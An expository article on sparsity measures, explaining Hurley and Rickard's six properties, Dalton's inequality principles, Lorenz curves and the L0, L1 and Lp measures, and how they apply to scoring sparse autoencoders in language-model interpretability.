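# Measures of sparsity: the six-property comparison and its use for scoring sparse autoencoders

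## Sparse codes and why their sparsity is scored

A vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero or negligible. Engineers look for sparse descriptions of sounds, images and other signals because a description with few active parts is easier to compress and to separate into its sources. A sparsity measure is a function that assigns a vector a number for how sparse it is. Signal processing has dozens of these functions, and they often rank the same vectors differently. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen of them against six properties, four of which come from economists' work on wealth inequality. They concluded that only one of them, the Gini index, has all six properties.

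The problem has since arisen in the study of neural networks. Researchers who want to know what a language model represents internally often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that converts the model's internal vectors into much longer ones that are mostly zeros. They judge an SAE partly by how sparse these longer vectors are, usually using the simplest measure, a count of the nonzero entries.

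### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated topics. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than the vector has numbers by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the overlapping directions.

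The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative or small values to exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

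Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation on each input. The code is the vector $f$, which lists the activations of all the latents on one token. The number of latents, $N$, is both the width of the dictionary and the length of the code. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

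A code can be very long and consist almost entirely of zeros. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million latents. The training targets ranged from 10 to 150 active latents per token.

A toy dictionary shows why we need to require sparsity. Suppose activation vectors have two entries and the dictionary has three directions, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$. The codes $[1, 1, 0]$, $[0, 0, 1.41]$ and $[0.5, 0.5, 0.71]$ all reconstruct the vector $(1,1)$ exactly, up to rounding, so reconstruction error cannot distinguish them. A preference for fewer active latents selects the second code, which amounts to claiming that the input contains only the diagonal feature, rather than two or three features at once. This ambiguity is far worse when the dictionary has many times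 more directions than the activation vector has entries.

Asking for sparsity assumes that only a few of the model's many features are present on any given token. Barez and colleagues trace the idea back to sparse coding, a line of work in neuroscience and signal processing on writing a signal as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If the assumption holds, it is reasonable to hope that a sparse code will recover the features themselves. Sparse codes are also easier to inspect, since a person can look through thirty active latents but not thirty thousand.

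Training must aim for both low reconstruction error and few active latents. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of nonzero entries, because the derivative of that count is zero almost everywhere. The first SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activations, which also shrank activations that should have stayed large. TopK SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroing the rest. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and zero values below it.

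*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on synthetic activations with known features, counts a latent as dead if it never activates on the evaluation data. Some researchers use a looser cutoff and also count latents that fire on, for example, fewer than 0.01% of inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, dead latents can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE. They also describe duplicated latents, where several dictionary entries point in nearly the same direction and tend to activate together. Both matter for scoring sparsity. For example, a dead latent adds a zero to every code but contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and it is not obvious whether that zero should count toward the code's sparsity.

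### How researchers compare SAEs

SAEs are usually compared on a plot of reconstruction quality against mean L0, the number of nonzero entries in the code averaged over tokens. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) wrote that this trade-off had dominated recent SAE development and was typically the main evidence for a new design. Because many other scores also change with L0, they advise training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, the range where earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

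Researchers measure an SAE's reconstruction quality in two ways. One is the fraction of the activation vector's variance that the SAE explains, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector. The other is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the L0 target from 80 to 160 had a limited effect on the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions.

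Making an SAE sparser can reduce the variance it explains. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a sweep of SAEs of width 8,192 on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. As the sparsity penalty rose, mean L0 fell from about 160 to about 23, and the variance explained fell from 0.75 to 0.53. No point on such a curve is best in an absolute sense. A new design counts as an improvement when its whole curve lies above the old one, meaning that it reconstructs better at the same L0. The best available trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction form the Pareto frontier.

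Researchers still work this way in late 2026. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) holds L0 at the value of an existing SAE and reports how much reconstruction improves. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), where AI coding agents carry out research projects, the instructions for the SAE project give a better frontier between reconstruction and sparsity as the primary objective. Researchers may keep using this comparison partly because the alternatives are noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the quality scores in Karvonen and colleagues' suite and found that none separated SAEs as clearly and steadily as plain reconstruction error did. A better place on the frontier may not mean a better dictionary, and Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient".

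### L0, L1, L2 and Lp

L0 belongs to a family of expressions that most sparsity measures use as building blocks. For the vector $[0, 1, 3, 5]$:

- L0 is the number of nonzero entries, which is 3.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute values, $0 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9$.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of squares, $\sqrt{0 + 1 + 9 + 25} = \sqrt{35} \approx 5.92$.

The general form, for any $p > 0$, is

$$\|c\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |c_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

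Setting $p = 1$ gives L1 and $p = 2$ gives L2. Work on sparsity also uses values of $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p = 1/2$ the example comes to about 24.7. Mathematicians call the measures with $p$ between 0 and 1 quasi-norms, because the value of a sum can exceed the sum of the values, which a norm does not allow. At $p = 1/2$ the vectors $[1, 0]$ and $[0, 1]$ each have the value 1, while their sum $[1, 1]$ has the value 4.

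Dropping the outer root and letting $p$ shrink toward zero gives L0. Any positive number raised to a tiny power is close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of nonzero entries. In the example, the sum is already 3.29 at $p = 0.1$. L0 is not a norm either, since doubling a vector doesn't change its L0.

### Two intuitions of sparsity

People call a vector sparse either because few of its entries are nonzero or because a few entries hold most of the total. Hurley and Rickard start from the second meaning, writing that in a sparse representation a small number of coefficients contain a large proportion of the energy.

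The count of nonzero entries and the concentration of the total often agree on which vector is sparser, but they disagree on vectors such as $u = [97, 1, 1, 1]$ and $v = [50, 50, 0, 0]$, which have the same number of entries and the same total. $v$ is sparser by the count, since it has two nonzero entries and $u$ has four. But $u$ is sparser by concentration, because a single entry holds 97% of its total, while the largest entry of $v$ holds only half.

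L0, the count of nonzero entries, is nearly useless for data that contain no exact zeros. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) examines a language model's raw activation vectors, whose entries are rarely exactly zero, so L0 would be close to the full length of almost every vector. The paper instead uses measures of concentration, including the Gini index and Hoyer's ratio, which compares L1 with L2. Hurley and Rickard similarly object that L0 counts a tiny nonzero entry the same as a large one. The problem is less severe for SAE codes because the encoder produces exact zeros, which make the count well defined, but L0 still gives a barely active latent the same weight as the strongest one.

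Concentration is also vague, because "most" needs a threshold. For example, one code might have one latent at 61 and 39 at 1, and another might have 20 latents at 5, so that both total 100. Covering half of the total takes one latent in the first code and ten in the second. But covering 90% takes 30 latents in the first and only 18 in the second, so by that threshold the second is more concentrated. The first is more concentrated again if we sum squared activations, which is what engineers usually mean by energy, because its largest latent then holds about 99% of the total. Concentration is therefore a family of measures, which can disagree with each other and with the count of active latents.

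### Across latents or across tokens

An SAE's codes for a text form a table with one row per token and one column per latent. Sparsity can refer to a row (how many latents are active on a token) or to a column (on how many tokens a latent is active). Neuroscientists make the same distinction for brain cells and call these population sparseness and lifetime sparseness, respectively. The same formula can measure both, and *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies one to many units responding to one stimulus and to one unit responding to many stimuli.

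Sparsity per token and sparsity per latent are linked by little more than an average. Mean L0 equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so in an SAE with 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of 50, latents fire on about 0.3% of tokens on average. Mean L0 does not determine how that firing is distributed among the latents. With four latents and four tokens, for example, each token could activate a different latent, giving every row (token) and every column (latent) one nonzero entry. If all four tokens instead activate the same latent, every row still has one nonzero entry, but one latent is always on and the other three are dead. A measure computed one row at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

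*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) uses codes of zeros and ones in which a fixed number of units fire on every input. Because the per-input count never varies, the paper instead measures how evenly the firing is spread over the units across the whole dataset.

SAE researchers also study columns. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and they argue that many dense latents track something real in the model. McDougall and colleagues add a separate training penalty on latents that fire too often, and an aggressive version of it could eliminate every latent above the same 10% threshold. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), the training penalty is a version of Hoyer's ratio computed for one latent across the samples in a batch. A Hoyer score reported for an autoencoder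 may therefore measure the sparsity of columns rather than of any single token's code. Below, sparsity means sparsity across latents for one token, the row, unless the column is named.

### When measures disagree

L0 and L1 go down as a vector gets sparser, while the Gini index goes up. Hurley and Rickard therefore write every measure as a function $S$ for which a higher number means sparser, so L1 becomes −L1. L0 can be converted either by negating the count of nonzero entries or by counting the zeros instead, as they do in their table. Both options rank vectors of equal length the same way, but they can give different rankings when lengths differ. For example, $[1, 1, 0]$ has fewer nonzero entries than $[1, 1, 1, 0, 0]$ but also fewer zeros, so it is sparser by the first option and less sparse by the second. Here L0 means the number of nonzero entries, and the corresponding $S$ is −L0.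 All fifteen measures ignore the order of the entries and their signs.

With the signs lined up, the disagreements are easy to see. The table adds a third vector, $w$, to the two from before.

| Vector | L0 | L1 | Share of the total in the largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = [97, 1, 1, 1]$ | 4 | 100 | 97% |
| $v = [50, 50, 0, 0]$ | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| $w = [10, 10, 10, 10]$ | 4 | 40 | 25% |

The sparsest vector is $v$ by −L0, $u$ by the share of the largest entry, and $w$ by −L1. Ranking $w$ first looks like a mistake under either intuition, since its entries are all equal and it scores well only because they are small. The two intuitions conflict over $u$ and $v$, and more examples will not settle the conflict. Hurley and Rickard instead asked how a score should change when the vector changes in a simple way, for instance when we double every entry or append a zero. Their six properties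 are rules of this kind, so choosing a measure means choosing which rules it must obey.

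## The six properties and how they depend on one another

By 1920 statisticians had several formulas for income inequality. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) judged them by how they responded to simple changes in the incomes. Hurley and Rickard's six properties come from that paper. Three of them, Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning, imply the other three. They also determine which pairs of vectors must be ranked the same way by every measure that satisfies them.

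### From incomes to signals

Hugh Dalton, a British economist, objected to inequality because it wastes welfare. An extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so a given national income produces the most welfare when everyone has an equal share. He defined inequality as the welfare an equal split would produce, divided by the welfare the actual split produces. Calculating this ratio requires knowing exactly how welfare depends on income, which nobody did. He therefore laid down four principles as tests for any plausible measure:

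- Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality, provided the transfer does no more than swap their positions.
- Raising all incomes by the same percentage lowers inequality.
- Giving everyone the same extra amount lowers inequality.
- Multiplying the number of people at every income level by the same factor leaves inequality unchanged.

Some natural formulas fail the transfer test, including the mean deviation, which is the average distance of incomes from their mean. Dalton pointed out that the mean deviation does not change if a tax on people just below the mean pays for pensions for the very poor.

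Three of Dalton's principles are among the six properties, as Robin Hood, Rising Tide and Cloning. Scaling contradicts his principle about percentages, which holds that raising every income by the same percentage reduces inequality. That principle follows from his definition of welfare. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of income, and two people earn 10 and 1,000. An equal split gives each 505, and Dalton's ratio is 1.35. If both incomes grow tenfold, the ratio falls to 1.23, because the welfare lost through the unequal split is now smaller relative to the total. Dalton added that the increase must be genuine, since counting incomes in shillings instead of pounds doesn't make them more equal. Economists later replaced this principle with scale invariance, which Hurley and Rickard use. It suits signals better, since turning up the volume of a recording is much like switching from pounds to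 shillings.

The Bill Gates and Babies properties came from signal processing. Hurley and Rickard credit them to a 2004 conference paper by Rickard and Fallon on the Gini index of speech. Two years later Rickard, in *Sparse Sources Are Separated Sources*, listed all six properties in words. Hurley and Rickard then wrote them as formulas, which allowed each property to be proved or disproved for each measure.

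### The six properties

We assume that neither the order nor the signs of the entries matter, so we can sort the entries and treat them as non-negative. In the formulas below, $c = [c_1, \dots, c_N]$ has at least one nonzero entry, the measure $S$ is higher for sparser vectors, and $\|$ joins two vectors end to end.

Robin Hood is Dalton's transfer principle. Moving an amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity. If $c_i > c_j$, then

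$$S([\dots, c_i - \alpha, \dots, c_j + \alpha, \dots]) < S(c) \quad \text{for } 0 < \alpha \le \tfrac{1}{2}(c_i - c_j).$$

For example, moving 1 from the 5 to the 1 turns $[0,1,3,5]$ into $[0,2,3,4]$, which must score lower. A transfer of exactly half the difference makes the two entries equal. Hurley and Rickard's formula excludes that case, but their proof of Babies uses it, so the formula above includes it. Dalton also allowed larger transfers, up to the whole difference, but these add nothing when order doesn't matter. For example, moving 3 from the 5 to the 1 leaves a 2 and a 4, just as moving 1 does.

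Scaling means that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged:

$$S(\alpha c) = S(c) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0.$$

So $[0,1,3,5]$ and $[0,2,6,10]$ must have the same score.

Rising Tide concerns addition instead. Adding the same positive number to every entry lowers sparsity:

$$S(c + \alpha) < S(c) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0, \text{ unless all entries of } c \text{ are equal.}$$

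Adding 0.5 to each entry of $[1,3,5]$ gives $[1.5, 3.5, 5.5]$, which must score lower. Vectors whose entries are all equal have to be an exception, because adding a constant only rescales them.

Cloning means that joining a vector to exact copies of itself leaves sparsity unchanged:

$$S(c) = S(c \,\|\, c) = S(c \,\|\, c \,\|\, c) = \dots$$

So $[0,1,3,5]$ must score the same as $[0,0,1,1,3,3,5,5]$. (Hurley and Rickard's list of examples has two slips here. The inequality for Rising Tide points the wrong way, and the cloned vector is missing its second 3 and second 5.)

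Bill Gates means that once an entry is large enough, making it larger raises sparsity. For every position $i$ there is some $\beta > 0$ such that, for every $\alpha > 0$,

$$S([\dots, c_i + \beta + \alpha, \dots]) > S([\dots, c_i + \beta, \dots]).$$

For example, $[0,1,3,20]$ must be sparser than $[0,1,3,5]$. The threshold $\beta$ is needed because raising a small entry can make a vector more even at first. In $[1,5]$, raising the 1 evens out the entries until it reaches 5, after which it starts to dominate. Hurley and Rickard write that the distribution becomes as sparse as possible when one individual becomes infinitely wealthy, which is stronger than their formula. The formula only requires that sparsity keep rising, not that it approach a maximum.

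Babies means that appending a zero raises sparsity:

$$S(c \,\|\, 0) > S(c).$$

Babies requires $[0,0,1,3,5]$ to be sparser than $[0,1,3,5]$. The all-zero vector is left out because Cloning gives $[0]$ and $[0,0]$ the same score, while Babies would require $[0,0]$ to score higher. Hurley and Rickard mention this restriction in words but not in their formula.

### Robin Hood and Scaling give Rising Tide

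Take a vector $c$ with mean $m$ and add $\alpha$ to every entry. The mean is now $m + \alpha$. Next, multiply every entry by $m/(m+\alpha)$, which restores the old total and, by Scaling, does not affect the score. Entry $c_j$ has become

$$c'_j = \frac{m}{m+\alpha}\,(c_j + \alpha), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad c'_j - m = \frac{m}{m+\alpha}\,(c_j - m).$$

Every entry has moved the same fraction of the way toward the mean, so none has crossed it. The entries above the mean have lost as much in total as the entries below it have gained, so a series of Robin Hood transfers from the higher entries to the lower ones produces the same result. Each transfer lowers sparsity, so $S(c + \alpha) = S(c') < S(c)$. If all the entries are equal, none of them moves, but the definition excludes this case.

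For example, adding 3 to each entry of $[1,3,5]$ gives $[4,6,8]$, and halving each entry then gives $[2,3,4]$, which has the original total of 9. Moving 1 from the 5 to the 1 in $[1,3,5]$ also gives $[2,3,4]$.

Dalton made essentially this argument in a footnote. He observed that if a fixed sum is available for raises, transfers from richer to poorer people can turn an equal percentage raise into an equal absolute raise. He thought the percentage raise already lowered inequality. Under Scaling, it leaves inequality unchanged, so the transfers account for the whole reduction.

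Hurley and Rickard do not list this implication and instead check Rising Tide separately for each measure. This led to at least one error. They report that L2/L1, the ratio of the two norms, satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling but not Rising Tide, which is impossible.

### Robin Hood and Scaling give Bill Gates

This is the first of the two implications that Hurley and Rickard prove. Choose the entry to be raised, and choose $\beta$ large enough to make it the largest. Let $T$ be the total of the vector at that point. To raise this entry by a further $\alpha$, take the same fraction $\Delta$ from every other entry and give it to the largest one. Each of these moves is a Robin Hood transfer in reverse, so each raises sparsity. Then divide every entry by $1 - \Delta$. This returns the other entries to their original values, and by Scaling it leaves the score alone. The largest entry has grown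 by

$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\Delta}\,T,$$

which equals $\alpha$ when $\Delta = \alpha/(\alpha + T)$. Any increase is therefore possible, and each one raises the score.

Getting from $[0,1,3,5]$ to $[0,1,3,20]$, for instance, requires $\alpha = 15$. The original total is 9, so $\Delta = 15/24 = 5/8$. Taking five eighths of the 1 and the 3 and adding it to the 5 produces $[0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5]$. Dividing by $3/8$ gives $[0,1,3,20]$.

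### Adding Cloning gives Babies

The second published proof begins with $N + 1$ copies of a vector $c$ with $N$ entries. By Cloning, this longer vector has the same score as $c$. We then divide each entry of the last copy equally among the matching entries of the other $N$ copies, leaving zeros in the last copy. These are again reversed Robin Hood transfers, so sparsity rises. The other copies have grown by a factor of $(N+1)/N$, and Scaling lets us shrink them back without changing the score. The result is $N$ copies of $c$ and $N$ zeros, which can be reordered into $N$ copies of $c \,\|\, 0$. By Cloning, it has the same score as $c \,\|\, 0$.

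With $c = [3,1]$ the steps are:

1. Clone to get three copies: $[3,1,3,1,3,1]$.
2. Empty the last copy into the other two: $[4.5,1.5,4.5,1.5,0,0]$. Sparsity rises.
3. Multiply by $2/3$: $[3,1,3,1,0,0]$.
4. Regroup as two copies of $[3,1,0]$.

Hence $[3,1,0]$ is sparser than $[3,1]$. The first transfer moves an amount from one 3 to another. Reversing it makes two unequal entries equal, so Robin Hood has to include transfers of exactly half the difference between them.

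Robin Hood and Scaling together do not imply Babies. L2/L1 satisfies both, but appending a zero changes neither norm, so the measure does not increase as Babies requires.

Any measure that satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning satisfies all six properties, and none of these three follows from the other two. The mean of the squared entries satisfies Robin Hood and Cloning but not Scaling. L2/L1 satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling but not Cloning, since appending a copy of the vector to itself divides the ratio by $\sqrt{2}$. A function that gives every vector the same score satisfies Scaling and Cloning but not Robin Hood.

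### Pastor and colleagues' axioms

Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues (2015), in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*, arrived at nearly the same reduced list. They start from five axioms, under different names:

| Axiom | Corresponding property in Hurley and Rickard |
|---|---|
| Continuity: a tiny change in the entries causes only a tiny change in the score | None |
| Symmetry | The background assumption about order |
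| Concentration | Robin Hood, stated in reverse |
| Scaling | Scaling |
| Replication | Cloning |

They treat Bill Gates, Babies and Rising Tide as consequences rather than axioms. They reuse Hurley and Rickard's proofs for Bill Gates and Babies. Their proof of Rising Tide is longer and uses quasi-convexity, which means that a weighted average of two vectors is less sparse than the sparser of the two. Adding a constant to a vector and rescaling is the same as averaging it with a vector of equal entries. Since a vector of equal entries has the lowest possible sparsity score, the average must be less sparse than the original vector.

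The five axioms do not imply quasi-convexity, although Pastor and colleagues claim they do. If two measures satisfy the axioms, scoring each vector by the lower of its two values gives a measure that also satisfies them but need not be quasi-convex. The direct argument from Robin Hood transfers relies on neither the claimed implication nor continuity.

Continuity is still an extra requirement, because it excludes measures such as L0 that jump when an entry changes from zero to a tiny positive number. Pastor and colleagues nevertheless mark L0 as continuous.

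### Strict and weak satisfaction

A measure satisfies a property strictly if the score must move in the required direction, and weakly if the score may also stay the same. Scaling and Cloning require the score to stay the same, so the distinction applies only to the other four properties.

A Robin Hood transfer never raises −L0 but does not always lower it, so −L0 satisfies Robin Hood weakly but not strictly. For example, moving one unit from the 5 to the 1 in $[0,1,3,5]$ leaves three nonzero entries, so −L0 does not change. Moving one unit from the 5 to the 0 gives four nonzero entries, so −L0 falls. Hurley and Rickard fail L0 on this property. Pastor and colleagues also state their axiom strictly, but they prove only the weak inequality for L0 and still pass it. The two papers agree about how L0 behaves but apply different standards.

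For measures with derivatives, Schur's criterion gives a quick test of weak Robin Hood. Kleiber (2017), in *Majorization and the Lorenz order*, dates it to 1923. For every pair of entries, it requires

$$(c_i - c_j)\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial c_i} - \frac{\partial S}{\partial c_j}\right) \ge 0.$$

A small increase in a larger entry must leave the score at least as high as the same increase in a smaller entry would. For −L1, both derivatives are −1, so the expression is always zero. Transfers therefore never change the score, and −L1 satisfies Robin Hood only trivially.

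Weak satisfaction alone is easy to achieve, since a constant function satisfies the weak form of all six properties. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, similarly note that the weak transfer principle allows measures that give every distribution the same value. The proofs above still work with weak inequalities throughout, so weak Robin Hood and Scaling together imply weak Rising Tide and weak Bill Gates, and adding Cloning gives weak Babies.

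The strict form of Bill Gates conflicts with Scaling on one-hot vectors, which have exactly one nonzero entry. For example, raising the 5 in $[0,0,5]$ to 6 multiplies the vector by 1.2, so Scaling requires the score to stay the same. This holds however large the entry becomes, but strict Bill Gates requires the score to rise eventually. No measure can satisfy both properties as Hurley and Rickard wrote them, including the Gini index, which they credit with all six.

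The general proof fails for one-hot vectors because the other entries are all zero, so nothing can be transferred from them. Hurley and Rickard's separate proof for the Gini index ends by claiming that a certain sum is positive, but for a one-hot vector that sum is zero. Requiring Bill Gates only when at least one of the other entries is nonzero fixes the problem. Hurley and Rickard already make a similar exception to Rising Tide for vectors whose entries are all equal. From here on, Bill Gates includes this exception for one-hot vectors.

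### The Lorenz curve

Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together settle many comparisons before anyone chooses a formula. A graph shows which ones. Sort the entries from smallest to largest, writing them $c_{(1)} \le \dots \le c_{(N)}$, and plot the share of the total held by the smallest $i$ entries against the share of entries counted:

$$L\!\left(\frac{i}{N}\right) = \frac{c_{(1)} + \dots + c_{(i)}}{c_{(1)} + \dots + c_{(N)}}.$$

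Connecting the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how income is distributed. For $[0,1,3,5]$ its heights at one quarter, one half, three quarters and one are 0, 0.11, 0.44 and 1. The curve is the diagonal if all the entries are equal, and for a one-hot vector it stays at zero until the last entry. Rickard also describes a version that uses the squares of the entries, so that the curve shows how a signal's energy is distributed.

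Scaling a vector does not change its Lorenz curve, because the curve plots only shares. Cloning does not change it either. A Robin Hood transfer raises some part of the curve and lowers none of it.

If the curve of $a$ is nowhere higher than the curve of $b$ and somewhere lower, then every measure with strict Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must rate $a$ as sparser. This is because we can clone both vectors to a common length and scale them to a common total, and by a classical theorem about majorization, a finite series of Robin Hood transfers then leads from $a$ to $b$. Majorization is a partial ordering of vectors that makes precise the vague notion that one vector is "less spread out" than another (Wang and Palomar, 2011, *Majorization Theory and Applications*).

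The vectors $[0,1,2]$ and $[1,3]$ have different lengths and totals, but their curves do not cross, and the curve of $[0,1,2]$ is lower. Two copies of $[0,1,2]$, doubled, give $[0,0,2,2,4,4]$. Three copies of $[1,3]$ give $[1,1,1,3,3,3]$. Three Robin Hood transfers of one unit each lead from the first of these longer vectors to the second:

- from a 2 to a 0, giving $[0,1,1,2,4,4]$;
- from a 4 to the remaining 0, giving $[1,1,1,2,3,4]$;
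- from the remaining 4 to the 2, giving $[1,1,1,3,3,3]$.

So $[0,1,2]$ is sparser than $[1,3]$ by every measure with the three properties.

When the curves cross, as they do for the earlier vectors $u = [97,1,1,1]$ and $v = [50,50,0,0]$, the three properties do not determine which vector is sparser. The smallest quarter of the entries holds 1% of the total in $u$ and nothing in $v$, so the curve of $v$ is lower there. The smallest three quarters hold 3% in $u$ and 50% in $v$, so the curve of $u$ is lower there. Measures that satisfy all three properties can rank this pair either way, depending on how much weight they give to each end of the curve. However, $w = [10,10,10,10]$, which −L1 ranked as the sparsest, must rank as the least sparse under the three properties because its curve is the diagonal.

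Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, proved the corresponding result for incomes: two distributions with the same mean have a ranking that does not depend on the choice of welfare function only when their Lorenz curves do not cross. Kreutz-Delgado and Rao (1998) used the idea in signal processing before Hurley and Rickard. In *Measures and algorithms for best basis selection*, they defined the admissible sparsity measures as those consistent with majorization. This in effect requires every admissible measure to satisfy weak Robin Hood, rather than treating it as one of six desirable properties.

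### Doubts about Cloning

Hurley and Rickard call Cloning "somewhat controversial", and in their conclusion they describe it as arguable for certain applications. They find that only two of the fifteen measures satisfy it.

Their defence starts from a vector whose entries are random draws from a fixed distribution. As the number of draws grows, the measured sparsity should settle on a value that depends on the distribution, not the number of draws. They tested the measures on longer and longer vectors drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 5, and only three settled: the Gini index, Hoyer's measure and a form of kurtosis that compares the entries' fourth powers with their squares.

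This argument supports a weaker property than Cloning. Hoyer's measure converges as the vector grows, even though cloning a short vector changes its score. The kurtosis formula used in the comparison shrinks toward zero as the vector grows, almost regardless of the distribution, so convergence does not guarantee that a measure describes the distribution. The argument also assumes that the entries are a sample. If the number of active entries matters in itself, because someone has to transmit or inspect each one, cloning a vector doubles the work.

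Under Cloning, splitting an amount into more entries can also make a vector sparser, contrary to the intuition based on counting. Yaish and colleagues study online platforms where one person can hold money in several accounts. They consider two people with 10 each, one of whom splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, which changes the vector from $[10,10]$ to $[10,9,1]$. The vector $[10,10]$ has the lowest possible score, and under Cloning and Scaling all vectors of equal entries share that score, whatever their length. The unequal vector $[10,9,1]$ must therefore be sparser than $[10,10]$, although it has more nonzero entries and no zeros.

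None of this arises when all the vectors have the same length. Measures that satisfy Robin Hood and Scaling then rank two vectors the same way whenever their Lorenz curves do not cross, and a measure that fails Cloning is no worse for comparing them.

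## L0, L1 and the Lp quasi-norms

L0, L1 and the Lp quasi-norms all raise each entry to a power $p$ and add up the results. Depending on $p$, the measure satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling or neither, but never both in their strict form. Researchers have used many of these measures as training penalties for SAEs. Because L1 fails Scaling, an L1 penalty makes activations smaller than the best reconstruction needs.

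### From p = 0 to p = 1

For a fixed $p$, the outer root in the definition of Lp does not affect which of two vectors scores higher. We can therefore work with the sum alone,

$$S_p(c) = -\sum_j c_j^{\,p},$$

where $p = 0$ means counting each nonzero entry as 1 and each zero as 0.

The table applies the usual norms, with the root restored, to the earlier Robin Hood and Scaling examples. Robin Hood requires the second score in each row to be lower than the first, and Scaling requires the third to equal the first.

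| Measure | $[0,1,3,5]$ | $[0,2,3,4]$ | $[0,2,6,10]$ | Robin Hood | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −L0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | weak only | holds |
| −Lp, $p = 1/2$ | −24.7 | −26.5 | −49.4 | strict | fails |
| −L1 | −9 | −9 | −18 | weak only, always a tie | fails |
| −L2 | −5.9 | −5.4 | −11.8 | reversed | fails |

Under the strict standard, −L0 satisfies Scaling but not Robin Hood, −Lp with $0 < p < 1$ satisfies Robin Hood but not Scaling, and −L1 satisfies neither. When $p > 1$, as with −L2, the more even vector gets the higher score.

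Hurley and Rickard prove the Robin Hood verdict for Lp with a derivative. If we move an amount $\alpha$ from a larger entry $c_i$ to a smaller entry $c_j$, only two terms of the sum change, and

$$\frac{dS_p}{d\alpha} = p\left[(c_i-\alpha)^{p-1} - (c_j+\alpha)^{p-1}\right].$$

$c_i - \alpha$ is the larger entry until the two are equal. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, the exponent $p - 1$ is negative, so the larger entry has the smaller power. The bracket is therefore negative, and the score falls throughout the transfer. At $p = 1$ both powers equal 1 and the derivative is zero. When $p$ is above 1, the derivative is positive and the score rises. In the example with $p = 1/2$, raising the 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the sum of square roots, while lowering the 5 to 4 removes 0.24, so the sum rises and the score falls.

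For $p$ above 0, these measures also fail Bill Gates. Raising the 5 in $[0,1,3,5]$ to 20 lowers the $p = 1/2$ score from −24.7 to −51.9, even though one entry now dominates the vector. A measure that satisfies strict Robin Hood can fail Bill Gates only if it also fails Scaling, because strict Robin Hood and Scaling together imply Bill Gates.

### Three ways to count

Hurley and Rickard's table defines L0 as the number of zeros in a vector, while SAE papers define it as the number of nonzeros. Pastor and colleagues use a third version, the fraction of entries that are nonzero.

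| Version of L0, higher meaning sparser | $[0,1,3,5]$ | Joined to a copy of itself | With a zero appended | Cloning | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of zeros | 1 | 2 | 2 | fails | holds |
| Minus the number of nonzeros | −3 | −6 | −3 | fails | fails (weak only) |
| Minus the nonzero share | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.60 | holds | holds |

All three satisfy Scaling and only the weak form of Robin Hood. But Hurley and Rickard's table gives the wrong verdict on Babies for L0 as used with SAEs, because appending a zero to a code leaves that L0 unchanged. This matters when comparing SAEs of different widths.

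Pastor and colleagues complain in a footnote that misleading notation led Hurley and Rickard to treat L0 as a measure of sparsity, when it measures the opposite. The objection is fair for Hurley and Rickard's text, which defines L0 as the number of nonzero entries, but not for their table, where more zeros give a higher score.

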